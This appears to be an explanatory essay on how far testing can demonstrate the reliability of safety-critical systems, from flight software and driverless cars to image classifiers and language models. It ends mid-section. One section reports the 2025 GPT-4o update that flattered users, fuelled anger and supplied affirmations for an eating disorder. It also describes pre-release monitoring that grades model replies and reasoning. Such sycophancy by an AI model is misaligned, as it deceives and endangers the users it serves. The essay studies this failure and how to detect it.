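In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA calculated how long it would take to test flight software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Such software would fail about once in 10 billion hours, so one copy would have to run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running side by side, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years. Butler and Finelli then examined three possible ways to shorten the test.

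Testing faster than real time helps if a system rarely has to act. If each test takes a tenth of a second, testing a system that receives one input a day could take about 1.3 years. A flight-control system receives at least ten inputs a second, so this approach saves no time unless the computer can run each test faster than real time.

Computers have become much faster since 1993. With 100,000 simulators, each running ten times faster than real time, a company could now complete 3 billion hours of testing in about four months. Littlewood and Strigini accept that cheap computing has made very long tests feasible, but point out that the result depends on the test equipment and on the program that checks the answers. If that program cannot recognise some kind of failure, even 3 billion hours will not reveal it.

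Another possibility is to repair faults as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. Butler and Finelli took data from an experiment in which one program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the aviation target after 23 repairs, but the last of those 23 faults would take about 340,000 years to appear. Littlewood explains that frequent faults tend to appear first, so later faults take longer to find and repairing them helps less. In data from large IBM systems, about a third of the faults would each appear only once in about 5,000 years of use. Koopman's heavy-tail argument applies the same reasoning to surprises on the road.

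The remaining option is redundancy, in which three teams write separate programs and the system follows the majority. If each program fails on one input in a million, independently of the others, two or more will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. Engineers could measure the first rate and calculate the second. But when researchers tested 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence predicted. Neural networks trained on the same data are likely to share mistakes too.

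A test can also make dependent programs look independent. Suppose each program fails once in 100,000 hours, and two of them fail together once in 10 million hours. Even a 100-year test would probably include no joint failure. Engineers who concluded that the programs fail independently would estimate about three system failures in 10 billion hours, less than 1/300 of the actual number.

Butler and Finelli conclude that engineers must either accept less demanding requirements or stop trying to measure such low failure rates by experiment. The software may still be reliable. Littlewood notes that the safety records of recent airliners supported claims that their makers could not have proved by testing before the aircraft entered service.

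### What a clean run predicts about the next one

In a 1993 paper that Littlewood summarises, Littlewood and Strigini showed that a system that has run for t hours without failing has only about a 50:50 chance of running for another t hours without failing. A simple version of the argument assumes that every failure rate was equally plausible before the test. A system with failure rate λ survives t hours with probability e^(−λt), so a clean run makes low rates more plausible. Averaging the chance of surviving another s hours over all rates, weighted by their new plausibility, gives

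chance of no failure in the next s hours = t ÷ (t + s)

If the further running time s equals the failure-free test time t, the chance of no failure during s is one half. After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of another 10 hours without failure is about 99%, but the chance of another 9,000 is only 10%.

Developers of a product with many users need to plan for this. Suppose a company tests a driverless car for 100,000 hours without a serious failure, then releases 1,000 cars that each drive ten hours a day. The fleet will drive another 100,000 hours in its first ten days, with an even chance of a serious failure.

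The even chance depends on assuming that all failure rates were equally plausible at the start. A team with good reason to expect a low failure rate can expect a longer run without failures. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini objected that people often cited their earlier paper for a fixed limit on what engineers can show, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. They had proposed no such limit, because what engineers can show depends on the system and the other evidence available.

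### Conservative Bayesian assessment

Bayesian methods can include that other evidence. An assessor gives each possible failure rate a starting probability, called a prior, and updates these probabilities with the test results. When a test produces few or no failures, the result depends heavily on the prior, and few people could justify a probability for every possible rate.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, ask assessors for much less. An assessor might say only, "I am 90% confident that this car's death rate is at most a hundredth of human drivers'." The method, called conservative Bayesian inference, considers every prior consistent with that statement and uses the one that gives the lowest confidence after the test. For a test without failures, the result is approximately

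clean miles needed = ln(19 × (1 − θ) ÷ θ) ÷ (p − ε)

Here p is the rate the team wants to demonstrate with 95% confidence, ε is the lower rate it designed the car to achieve, and θ is the team's confidence before the road test that the car achieves ε. The 19 comes from the odds of 95 to 5. Zhao and colleagues set p at the 2013 US death rate for human drivers, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and ε at a hundredth of that. The rule of three would require about 275 million miles without a death.

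| Confidence before the road test | Clean miles needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | None |

Zhao and colleagues give the figures for 10% and 90%, and the other two follow from the formula. The last row shows how much the prior can reduce the testing needed. Someone who is already 95% confident that the car is 100 times safer than human drivers doesn't need a road test to be 95% confident that it is at least as safe as they are. The method reduces the driving needed by requiring stronger evidence from other sources.

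The team must have that evidence before the road test, and it has to support a failure rate well below the one the team wants to claim. Zhao and colleagues suggest starting with the records of similar systems. If engineers had verified many earlier systems in the same way, the share that proved free of dangerous faults over long use would give a first value for θ. The team should then lower θ to allow for doubts about the records, and could raise it if simulations produce no failures.

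Since nobody can prove that a car's neural networks are correct, Zhao and colleagues rely mainly on simpler safety systems that can stop the car. These may not need machine learning, and engineers can verify them by conventional methods. But Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody was collecting data on how often a property that engineers had "proved" later turned out to be false. Without such data, a figure of 90% is largely a matter of judgement.

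Littlewood describes a similar argument for a complex system with a simple backup. Suppose tests show that the complex system fails on one demand in 10,000, and other evidence gives a 99% chance that the backup has no faults at all. If a fault in the backup does not make the complex system more likely to fail, the probability that both fail is at most

0.0001 × 0.01 = 0.000001

or one in a million. This assumption is easier to defend than the assumption that two imperfect programs fail independently. The backup still has to be simple enough to have a realistic chance of being perfect.

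Once failures occur, conservative Bayesian inference can require many more test miles than a conventional calculation. Suppose a company wants to show a death rate of no more than 0.872 per 100 million miles, 20% below the human rate, and its cars have been involved in 43 deaths. A conventional calculation would require about 5 billion miles. The conservative method, starting with 90% confidence in the lower rate, would require about 79 billion, because so many deaths make it much harder to believe that the car meets its original design goal.

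A new city or software version also adds to the miles a car must be tested. Suppose a car has driven the 69 million clean miles in one city. If the company is certain that the car will be at least as safe in a second city, it needs no further test miles there. If it is 99% confident, it needs about 19 million more, and if it is 80% confident, about 170 million. The same figures apply to replacing one software version with another, so retraining a model can require millions more test miles even if the developers are fairly sure that they have not made it worse.

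All these calculations assume that failures are independent from one mile or test to the next. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) extends the method to assessors who doubt this. A very long run without failures can eventually reduce their confidence in the system, because it may suggest that the tests are too alike rather than that the system is reliable.

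The records also need enough detail to tell different kinds of failure apart. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that can override a car's planned move. In an invented log of 50,000 decisions, the monitor intervenes twice without need and twice fails to intervene when it should. A log that gave only the total of four failures would not distinguish needless braking from missed danger. They found that such records can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when an assessor tries to use them conservatively. Classifying the failures can be difficult, because if the car brakes and nothing happens, someone has to reconstruct what would have happened without braking.

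### The RAND mileage study

The best-known use of this arithmetic is *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study by Kalra and Paddock for the RAND Corporation, a research organisation. It calculates that driverless cars would have to travel about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate was no higher than human drivers'. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

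Kalra and Paddock also calculated how many miles are needed to estimate a rate to within 20%, and how many to show that the cars are 20% better than human drivers.

| Goal, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show a rate no worse than human drivers', with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Estimate the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
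| Show a rate 20% lower than human drivers' | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The 8.8 billion miles come from the number of deaths needed to estimate the death rate within 20%. The margin of error on a count of x deaths is about 1.96 × √x, so a 20% margin requires (1.96 ÷ 0.2)², or about 96 deaths. At the human rate, that takes 8.8 billion miles. A car that really is 20% safer needs the 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of passing the test. With 5 billion miles, its chance would be only 50%. If the car were just 5% safer, the test would take 215 billion miles.

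These calculations assume that the death rate for human drivers is known and fixed, but it fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not show before release that autonomous vehicles were safe in terms of deaths and injuries. They recommended other test methods, pilot projects, and regulations that change as evidence accumulates.

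### Waymo's 271 million miles

Ten years later, Waymo has driven almost the distance in the first row. In September 2026 it published an analysis of 271.3 million driverless miles in five US metropolitan areas through June. Its cars had 82% fewer crashes causing any injury than expected for human drivers over the same distance, and 95% fewer causing serious injury or death.

| Outcome | Expected for human drivers | Waymo |
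|---|---|---|
| Crashes with any injury | About 1,024 | About 183 |
| Crashes with serious injury or death | About 58 | About 3 |

These counts follow from the percentages and differences that Waymo reports. Chance can't explain gaps this large. The largest adjustment in the comparison assumes that people don't report 32% of injury crashes to the police. Without it, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%. Waymo also adjusts for where in each city its cars drive, but not for the time of day. The comparison leaves out freeways, and none of the five areas gets much snow.

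The results are much weaker evidence about deaths. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 271 million miles, so even a record with no deaths would only just meet the usual standard of evidence. That national rate includes freeways and country roads, so it only roughly approximates the rate on the streets where Waymo operates. Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths because it has not yet driven enough miles for a statistically significant result.

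By contrast, a company whose cars reduced injuries by 82% could demonstrate an improvement in fewer than ten million miles. Demonstrating the same reduction in deaths would take about 70 times as many miles, because injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths. Fewer serious injuries probably mean fewer deaths, but a company that infers this is assuming that its cars have no unusual way of causing fatal crashes.

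Waymo drove these miles with no one at the wheel after it had decided the cars were ready, so it could not have used them to justify its first release. The miles also span many versions of the software and hardware. Waymo combines the versions because dividing the miles would make each comparison less precise, and notes that recent driving makes up a growing share of the total. The combined results are good evidence about the service as a whole but weaker evidence about the next version. If one version drove 20 million miles without a death, the rule of three would put the upper limit on its death rate at 15 per 100 million miles, about 14 times the human rate. A low average can also hide defects such as those behind Waymo's recalls in 2026.

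### Forecasting rare answers from language models

Language models can produce a rare failure soon after release because they receive so many queries. If 1,000 random test queries produce no unwanted answers, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 0.3%. At that rate, a million queries would produce about 3,000 unwanted answers. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a method developed at Anthropic that gets more information from each test query that produces no unwanted answer.

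Because a language model can answer the same query differently each time, Jones and colleagues measure each query's probability of producing an unwanted answer. They can estimate this probability by asking the query many times, or calculate it directly for a specific answer from the model's probabilities for each word. A query with a one-in-a-million chance of producing an unwanted answer and one with a one-in-100 chance would both usually pass a single test, but the second is far more worrying.

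The method then uses extreme-value theory, a branch of statistics that describes the highest values in large samples. Jones and colleagues convert each probability p into a score:

score = −ln(−ln p)

Among the highest-scoring queries, they expect a straight-line relation:

ln(share of queries with a higher score) = a × score + b

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. To forecast the most dangerous of n queries, they extend the line to the score that only one query in n should exceed, and convert that score back to a probability.

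In practice, this means that log₁₀ p moves toward zero by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. In this invented example, the exponent shrinks by a third at each step:

| Share of queries | They produce an unwanted answer with a probability of at least | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁶, or 0.0001% | Test |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁴, or 0.01% | Test |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻²·⁶⁷, or about 0.2% | Forecast |
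| 1 in 100,000 | 10⁻¹·⁷⁸, or about 1.7% | Forecast |

In this example, a test of 1,000 queries with one answer each would almost certainly have found no unwanted answers. The developer would still learn from the forecast that, among 100,000 queries, at least one is likely to produce an unwanted answer about once in 60 attempts.

Jones and colleagues checked their forecasts against large sets of queries whose probabilities they had measured. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases involving misuse. Across all the test sizes they tried for misuse, 72% of forecasts were that close. Their method underestimated the probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

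The forecasts' average error across all sizes was a factor of about 50. Since 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten, the rest must have been off by a factor of about 3,000 or more on average. Most of those misses probably involved very small probabilities, because the forecast and true probabilities differed by less than two percentage points on average.

Small probabilities can also add up over many queries. If 100,000 queries each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing an unwanted answer, the chance of at least one such answer is about 63%. Jones and colleagues forecast this combined risk too, and their forecasts from 1,000 queries were off by a factor of about 20 on average.

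Most of the misuse experiments measured the probability of one exact answer or keyword, which takes less computation than judging every possible wording. In a smaller experiment with repeated answers, the method's predictions of when the highest probability would exceed one half were correct 75% of the time. The forecasts covered at most a few thousand times as many queries as the test, while a popular model receives billions. Forecasting for that many queries requires extending the line much further, even though it is still fitted to only ten points.

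The method also assumes that the test queries and the queries after release come from the same distribution. This was true in the experiments because Jones and colleagues drew both sets from the same collection of generated queries. They suggest that developers test on past queries or queries from a small trial release, and update the forecasts as new queries arrive. But people who want a harmful answer can change their approach when an attempt fails, and other users find new uses for a model. As with unseen kinds of road scene, the test data may contain nothing like the queries these users will send. If one query in 10,000 after release is of a kind missing from the test, and half of those queries produce an unwanted answer, a million queries will produce about 50 unwanted answers that the forecast did not account for.

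## Checking whether test scores predict performance after release

A test set can give the wrong failure rate and still rank models correctly, as the mostly-dogs test set did for the two pet classifiers. The best evidence that rankings stay the same when the test set changes comes from image classifiers, because researchers have scored thousands of them on pairs of test sets. They have also found cases where the ranking reverses.

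### ImageNetV2

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test set, ImageNetV2, by repeating the steps ImageNet's developers had taken. They searched the photo website Flickr for images uploaded in about the same years as the originals, asked online workers to pick the ones that showed each class, and kept 10,000. Classifiers were about 10 to 14 percentage points less accurate on ImageNetV2 than on ImageNet, but their ranking hardly changed.

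| Classifier | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

A straight line describes the relation well:

new accuracy ≈ 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2 percentage points

For ResNet-152, the formula gives 66.7%, close to the actual 67.0%.

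Later models improved more on the new images than on the original ones, gaining 1.11 points on the new set for each extra point on the original. If almost ten years of tuning classifiers on the original test images had made the models fit those images too closely, later models would have improved less on the new images. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably slightly harder. They assembled two more test sets from the same pool of Flickr photographs to see how much the selection of images mattered.

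| How they chose the images | Average share of workers who picked each image | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| To match the shares for the original images | 73% | −11.8 points |
| At random from images that at least 70% of workers picked | 85% | −3.2 points |
| The ten most-picked images in each class | 93% | +2.1 points |

Recht and colleagues checked the labels in all three sets by hand, yet the method of selection alone changed accuracy by about 14 points, roughly the gap between the best and worst of nearly all the neural networks they tested. Accuracy on such a test therefore depends heavily on a detail of data collection that most users of the test would never notice.

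The ranking is less certain among the best models, which are usually the ones a team chooses between. PNASNet and NASNet scored 0.4 points apart on the original images and tied on the new ones, where each score had a margin of error of about 0.9 points.

### Accuracy on the line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, looked for the same pattern in other shifts, using more than 3,000 trained models. These ranged from modern neural networks to much older methods. For each shift, they measured every model's accuracy on a held-out test set and on shifted data, and transformed both scores:

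transformed score = Φ⁻¹(accuracy)

Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value, and its inverse turns an accuracy of 50% into 0, 84% into 1 and 97.7% into 2. The transformation stretches the top of the scale, where going from 98% to 99% halves a model's errors. Miller and colleagues then fitted a straight line to the transformed scores and calculated R², the share of the variation that the line accounts for.

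| Training data | Shifted data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | A new set collected in a similar way | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | The same test images with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images | Later years, scored on the worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photographs, models first trained on ImageNet | New camera locations | 66 | 0.881 |
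| Wildlife photographs, models trained from scratch | New camera locations | 63 | 0.536 |

Changing a model's settings, training time or amount of training data usually moved it along the line rather than off it. Taori and colleagues used a line of this kind to define effective robustness. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) reports that agreement between models, which can be measured without labels, can follow a similar line.

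Recht and colleagues suggest how such a line could arise. Suppose every image has a difficulty and every classifier a skill, and a classifier is right with probability Φ(skill − difficulty). If the difficulties follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², then

accuracy = Φ((skill − μ) ÷ √(σ² + 1))

A new test set changes μ and σ, but a more skilful classifier still scores higher. With σ² = 1, raising μ from 0 to 0.7 lowers the score of a classifier with a skill of 2 from 92% to 82%, and that of a classifier with a skill of 1 from 76% to 58%. The explanation assumes that all classifiers find the same images hard, which would not be true of a classifier that relies on the background and one that relies on the object's shape.

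These results support ranking models on an unrepresentative test set, but they weaken the case for building one. If the models' accuracies fall almost exactly on the line, the OOD test set ranks the models in the same order as the held-out test set, which the team already has. The OOD set then helps only to estimate how far accuracy will fall. It changes the choice of model only when accuracies depart from the line. Both studies compared one collected dataset with another, and neither measured how a released product performed.

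Miller and colleagues found several shifts with no clear linear relationship between held-out accuracy and accuracy on the shifted data. On Camelyon17, the WILDS dataset of tissue images from different hospitals, models with 95% held-out accuracy scored between about 50% (chance) and 95% at a new hospital. Random noise in CIFAR-10 images gave an R² of 0.44, which rose to 0.93 when the noise had the same statistical structure as the images. Their mathematical analysis shows that the relationship can fail when someone who knows the models chooses the shift. A team therefore can't assume that the relationship will hold for a test set built from one model's failures.

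### Rankings that reverse

On some real data, models with better held-out accuracy do worse after a shift. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) studied this on Camelyon17 in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*. They took ten networks trained with different random seeds and produced 1,000 models by retraining only the last layer of each, using ten new seeds and between one and ten passes through the data. Among models from the same original network, those with slightly higher held-out accuracy tended to be less accurate at the new hospital.

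Held-out accuracy differed little between models, so Teney and colleagues trained 24,000 more in groups of 24, with a penalty that discouraged the models in each group from relying on the same features. The new models' scores covered a wider range. Across these models, accuracy at the new hospital first rose with held-out accuracy, then fell as held-out accuracy rose further.

Earlier studies could easily have missed this reversal. It disappeared when Teney and colleagues plotted only the standard models trained for ten passes and combined all ten original networks. The plot then showed only a group of models with similar held-out scores and very different scores at the new hospital.

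They also found reversals, to varying degrees, in four of five other datasets. In one, most water birds appear against water, so a model can guess the bird from the background. The version of a model with the best held-out accuracy during training was often not the best on the shifted data. Developers commonly save the version with the best held-out score and discard the rest, so they may throw away the best version for a new setting before any OOD test begins.

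These findings are compatible with the lines that Miller and colleagues fitted. A line can fit models scoring from 20% to 80% almost exactly even when the order reverses among models within a point or two of each other. Held-out accuracy is therefore good for rejecting weak models but much less reliable for making the final choice among models with similar scores.

### Benchmarks that leave out the harmful shift

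In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue that a clean line between in-distribution and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy can be a sign of a badly chosen test set. A model may rely on spurious features, which help it on its training data but are unreliable elsewhere. If those features still predict the right answer in the test set, the model will score well. The researchers derive the conditions under which a shift would expose this reliance, and show that accuracy on the line disappears when those conditions hold. Most of the leading OOD datasets they examined still showed the line.

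Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a model that learned to detect collapsed lungs from X-rays, many of which showed a chest tube that doctors had inserted after making the diagnosis. Suppose one model relies heavily on the tube and detects 95% of collapsed lungs when there is a tube and 40% when there isn't, while another uses only the lung's appearance and detects 80% either way.

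| Test images of collapsed lungs | Share with a tube | Detected by the tube model | Detected by the lung model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out set | 80% | 84% | 80% |
| OOD set from a second hospital | 75% | 81% | 80% |
| Patients not yet treated | 0% | 40% | 80% |

The second hospital's images still favour the tube model because doctors there also insert tubes, even though the images are an OOD test set that may come from different scanners and patients. The ranking would reverse only if a test included enough untreated patients to bring the share with a tube below about 73%. This test set mostly leaves out untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis.

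One objection is that a line may accurately reflect the world. If doctors everywhere insert tubes and the product will only check X-rays of treated patients, the tube is a reliable clue. The argument against a benchmark is strongest when a team uses the benchmark to claim that its model doesn't rely on such clues. It is weaker when the benchmark is used for other purposes, since the same dataset could still measure how well a model performs on images from a new scanner.

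Salaudeen and colleagues recommend building tests from events, such as a pandemic, that break old connections between features and right answers. Stanford HAI reports that they also advise preferring benchmarks on which higher held-out accuracy doesn't reliably come with higher accuracy on shifted data. However, this pattern doesn't prove that a test exposes spurious features. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy data and irrelevant features can be enough to make shifted accuracy fall as held-out accuracy rises. A team still has to identify the spurious feature and check that its connection with the right answer changes in the test set.

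### Averages that hide reversals

A strong linear relationship between models' held-out and OOD accuracy on a whole test set can also hide a reversal in part of it. Suppose model B scores higher than model A on the held-out set. On 750 of 1,000 OOD images, A is right on 70% and B on 66%. On the other 250, A is right on 60% and B on 90%. Overall, B scores 72% and A 67.5%, although B is less accurate on the group that makes up three quarters of the images.

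Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched well-known datasets for subsets of OOD examples on which models with higher held-out accuracy tend to have lower OOD accuracy. They trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset and recorded which OOD examples each one got right. Their program then looked for a subset of a given size on which this negative correlation was strongest. They checked the result with models that the search had not used.

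| Dataset | What changes | OOD examples | Largest subset with a correlation below −0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | Hospital system | 71,433 | 55,000 (77%) |
| Online comments | Demographic groups | 52,823 | 25,000 (47%) |
| Tissue images | Hospital | 146,722 | 60,000 (41%) |
| Wildlife photographs | Camera location | 6,122 | 1,500 (25%) |
| Everyday objects | From photographs and paintings to sketches | 3,929 | 250 (6%) |

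For the chest X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 over all the images and −0.60 over the selected 77%. It stayed strongly positive in randomly chosen subsets. It was near zero in subsets of the images that most models got wrong, so difficult or mislabelled images alone don't explain the reversal.

However, the program was looking for reversals, and the check used new models on the same images, so it doesn't show that a similar share of new patients would produce a reversal. Disorders of the membrane around the lungs affected 68% of the selected patients and 61% of all patients, which is too small a difference for a doctor to recognise the group. The correlation also doesn't measure how much accuracy is lost. In the invented example, B loses only four points on the larger group.

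A team that already knows which groups matter can report a score for each, but it needs enough cases in every group. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) trained a classifier on 800 tissue images from two hospitals. They arranged the data so that 98% of the cancer images came from one hospital and 98% of the healthy images from the other, which meant the classifier could use each hospital's colour cast as a shortcut. To choose the best version during training, they used 200 labelled validation images. Only two of these showed cancer from the hospital that supplied mostly healthy images, and only two showed healthy tissue from the other.

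| | Validation images | Final test images |
|---|---|---|
| Images in each rare group | 2 | 1,700 |
| Accuracy averaged over the four groups | 75.0% | 55.3% |
| Accuracy on the worst group | 0% | 9.2% |

The classifier was right on 99% of validation images. Its only two errors were on the two images in one rare group, and it got both images in the other rare group right. Those two correct answers raised the average accuracy across groups by 25 points. A classifier that is right half the time on a group has a 25% chance of getting both of two images right and a 25% chance of getting both wrong.

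In the nine datasets that Delzer and Bender tested, the average over groups was too high in five and too low in four, mostly by less than four points. Tiny groups can therefore make a score too high or too low. A team that tries many versions and keeps the highest-scoring one is more likely to overestimate performance, because choosing this way favours lucky results.

### How a test set ages

An OOD test set measures how a model handles an unfamiliar shift only if the model's training data doesn't already include that shift. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) explain in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* that researchers in the ImageNet era designed OOD test sets in visual styles that were missing from the training data. Modern training sets gathered from the web cover many styles and may include the ones in the test. Removing exact copies of the test images doesn't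 solve this, because a model can learn what sketches look like from other sketches.

Suppose a model is right on 95% of images of the kinds it was trained on and 70% of all others. It scores 70% on a test made up entirely of unfamiliar kinds. If its training data later include the kinds that make up 40% of that test, its score rises to 80%, although it handles unfamiliar images no better than before. Users who send images of the newly included kinds benefit, but the score is now a worse measure of how the model will handle unfamiliar images.

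Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues ran into this problem with models trained on images and text from the web. On the subsets where ordinary classifiers showed a reversal, these models' scores on the two kinds of data were positively correlated, with coefficients from 0.62 to 1.00. They warn against treating this as robustness, because the models may have seen the public test images, or both datasets may have been equally unfamiliar to them. Someone without access to the training data can't easily tell which.

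Older tests for spurious features often supply a skewed training set, such as one in which water birds nearly always appear on water, and check whether a model learns the wrong clue. This works poorly for models already trained on web data. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) instead looked for misleading clues in the 11,225 questions about images, out of 55,911, that OpenAI's GPT-4o got wrong. One example is an umbrella that makes a sunny scene look rainy. They generated images with and without each clue to check its effect, and ended up with 124 kinds of misleading clue.

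All 15 models tested scored between 15% and 38% on the original 124 questions, below the 41% expected from guessing. The same models scored between 64% and 85% on ordinary questions from the same sources. The low scores, particularly GPT-4o's own 15%, are partly due to selecting questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do much better. Training one model on generated examples of some of the clues raised its accuracy on clues it hadn't trained on from 35.2% to 78.4%, but its overall performance fell by about 14%. A later model with a high score on this test could therefore be worse at other tasks.

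Conditions after release can also change in ways that no earlier test set could include. In *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026) give the example of COVID-19, when new variants, vaccines, earlier infections and treatments changed which groups of patients doctors needed to distinguish. A test set from early 2020 contains no vaccinated patients. Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues also prove that training a model to protect the worst-off known group does not directly control its errors on a group the team has left out.

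### Comparing a test set with past releases

A team can check how well its test set predicts performance by using products it has already released:

1. Score every past release on the same version of the test set.
2. Label a random sample of the inputs each release received in use, and calculate its failure rate there.
3. Forecast each release's failure rate from its test score, using only the results of earlier releases.
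4. Compare the forecasts with the measured rates, and report the size of the errors alongside the forecast for the next release.

In this invented example, the team multiplies each test failure rate by the average ratio between the two rates in earlier releases.

| Release | Failure rate on the test | Forecast for real use | Measured in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | None | 2.0% |
| 2 | 6% | 1.5% | 1.8% |
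| 3 | 5% | 1.4% | 1.0% |
| 4 | 4% | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| 5 | 3% | 0.9% | 1.2% |

The worst forecast was off by a factor of 1.6. If a sixth release fails on 2% of the test, the forecast is about 0.6%, and an error as large as the worst so far would mean a real rate of about 0.4% or 1.0%. But with only four past errors, the next has a one in five chance of being larger than all of them, even if forecasting errors vary at random in the same way each time. The last two forecasts were both too low, possibly because the test set is becoming outdated or developers have been fitting the system to it.

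The team can look for overfitting by randomly splitting its test set when collecting it and hiding one half. Recht and colleagues wanted to use such a hidden half for ImageNet or CIFAR-10 but knew of none. With 1,000 cases in each half and an accuracy of about 90%, a difference of more than about 2.6 points is unlikely to be chance. If the score on the visible half is higher by more than that, the developers have probably tuned the system to those cases. Each use of the hidden half makes it less independent, so the team should save it for important decisions.

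The hidden half of the test set goes out of date as fast as the visible half when the world changes or models train on more of the web. The team therefore also needs to collect new cases from time to time. A small change in how people select images can move accuracy by 14 points, so the team should run some old releases on the new set too, to tell whether a lower score comes from a worse model or a harder test.

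Few teams have enough data for this comparison. As in the RAND mileage study, measuring a failure rate to within 20% takes about 96 failures. If 1% of cases fail, that means about 9,600 labelled cases for each release. For a medical model, the right answer may not be known until months later, if ever. Most teams also release only versions that did well on the test, so they have no record of how low-scoring versions would have done in use. A new product has no past releases to compare.

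A method that needs fewer labels is to save old versions of the model, including rejected ones, and run them all on one labelled random sample of recent real inputs. The same 9,600 labels then serve every version, and changes in users or weather can't distort the comparison. This works for an X-ray classifier, because its output doesn't change the image. It works less well for a self-driving car, whose steering affects what its cameras record next, or for a chatbot, whose replies affect what the user types. The same difficulty arises when OpenAI replays conversations to make forecasts for its GPT-5-series models.

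## Replaying real conversations to test a language model

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and four days later the company began withdrawing the update. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* relays an example from Bloomberg, in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger pangs and dizziness, and ChatGPT supplied them.

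The update had been through several checks, which OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes.

| Check | Result | What it lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed test sets for maths, coding, chat and personality | Generally good | Enough breadth and depth to catch sycophancy |
| Safety tests | Did not block the release | Attention to harm without a malicious user, beyond topics such as suicide and health |
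| Hands-on testing by experts | Some said the model felt slightly off | An explicit instruction to look for sycophancy |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model | A measure of sycophancy |

OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time but had no release test for it. It released the update despite the experts' doubts because the trial had gone well.

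Real users were asking their own questions in the trial, so unrealistic inputs can't explain its result. But representative inputs are of little use for finding a fault if nobody checks the outputs for it. The trial instead measured whether people liked the answers, through ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. OpenAI had also begun to use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward in training, so the trial partly measured what the training had encouraged.

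### How deployment simulation works

OpenAI has since developed a method called deployment simulation, which tests a new model on real conversations before any user sees its answers. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with an earlier model, after software has removed identifying details. Keep each conversation up to the chosen message and delete everything after it.
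2. Have the candidate, the model awaiting release, write the next reply.
3. Run an automated audit of the new replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Add any new kinds to the list, settle on fixed grading instructions for each kind, and have a grading model count the replies that show it. The share of such replies is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same instructions to the model's real replies and compare the two rates.

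If the grader flags 20 of 100,000 replayed replies as harassment, the forecast is 20 per 100,000. For some kinds of misbehaviour, the grader also reads the candidate model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. A reply counts as a fabricated fact, for instance, only if the model presents something as true after indicating in its reasoning that it is false.

### What the replayed conversations represent

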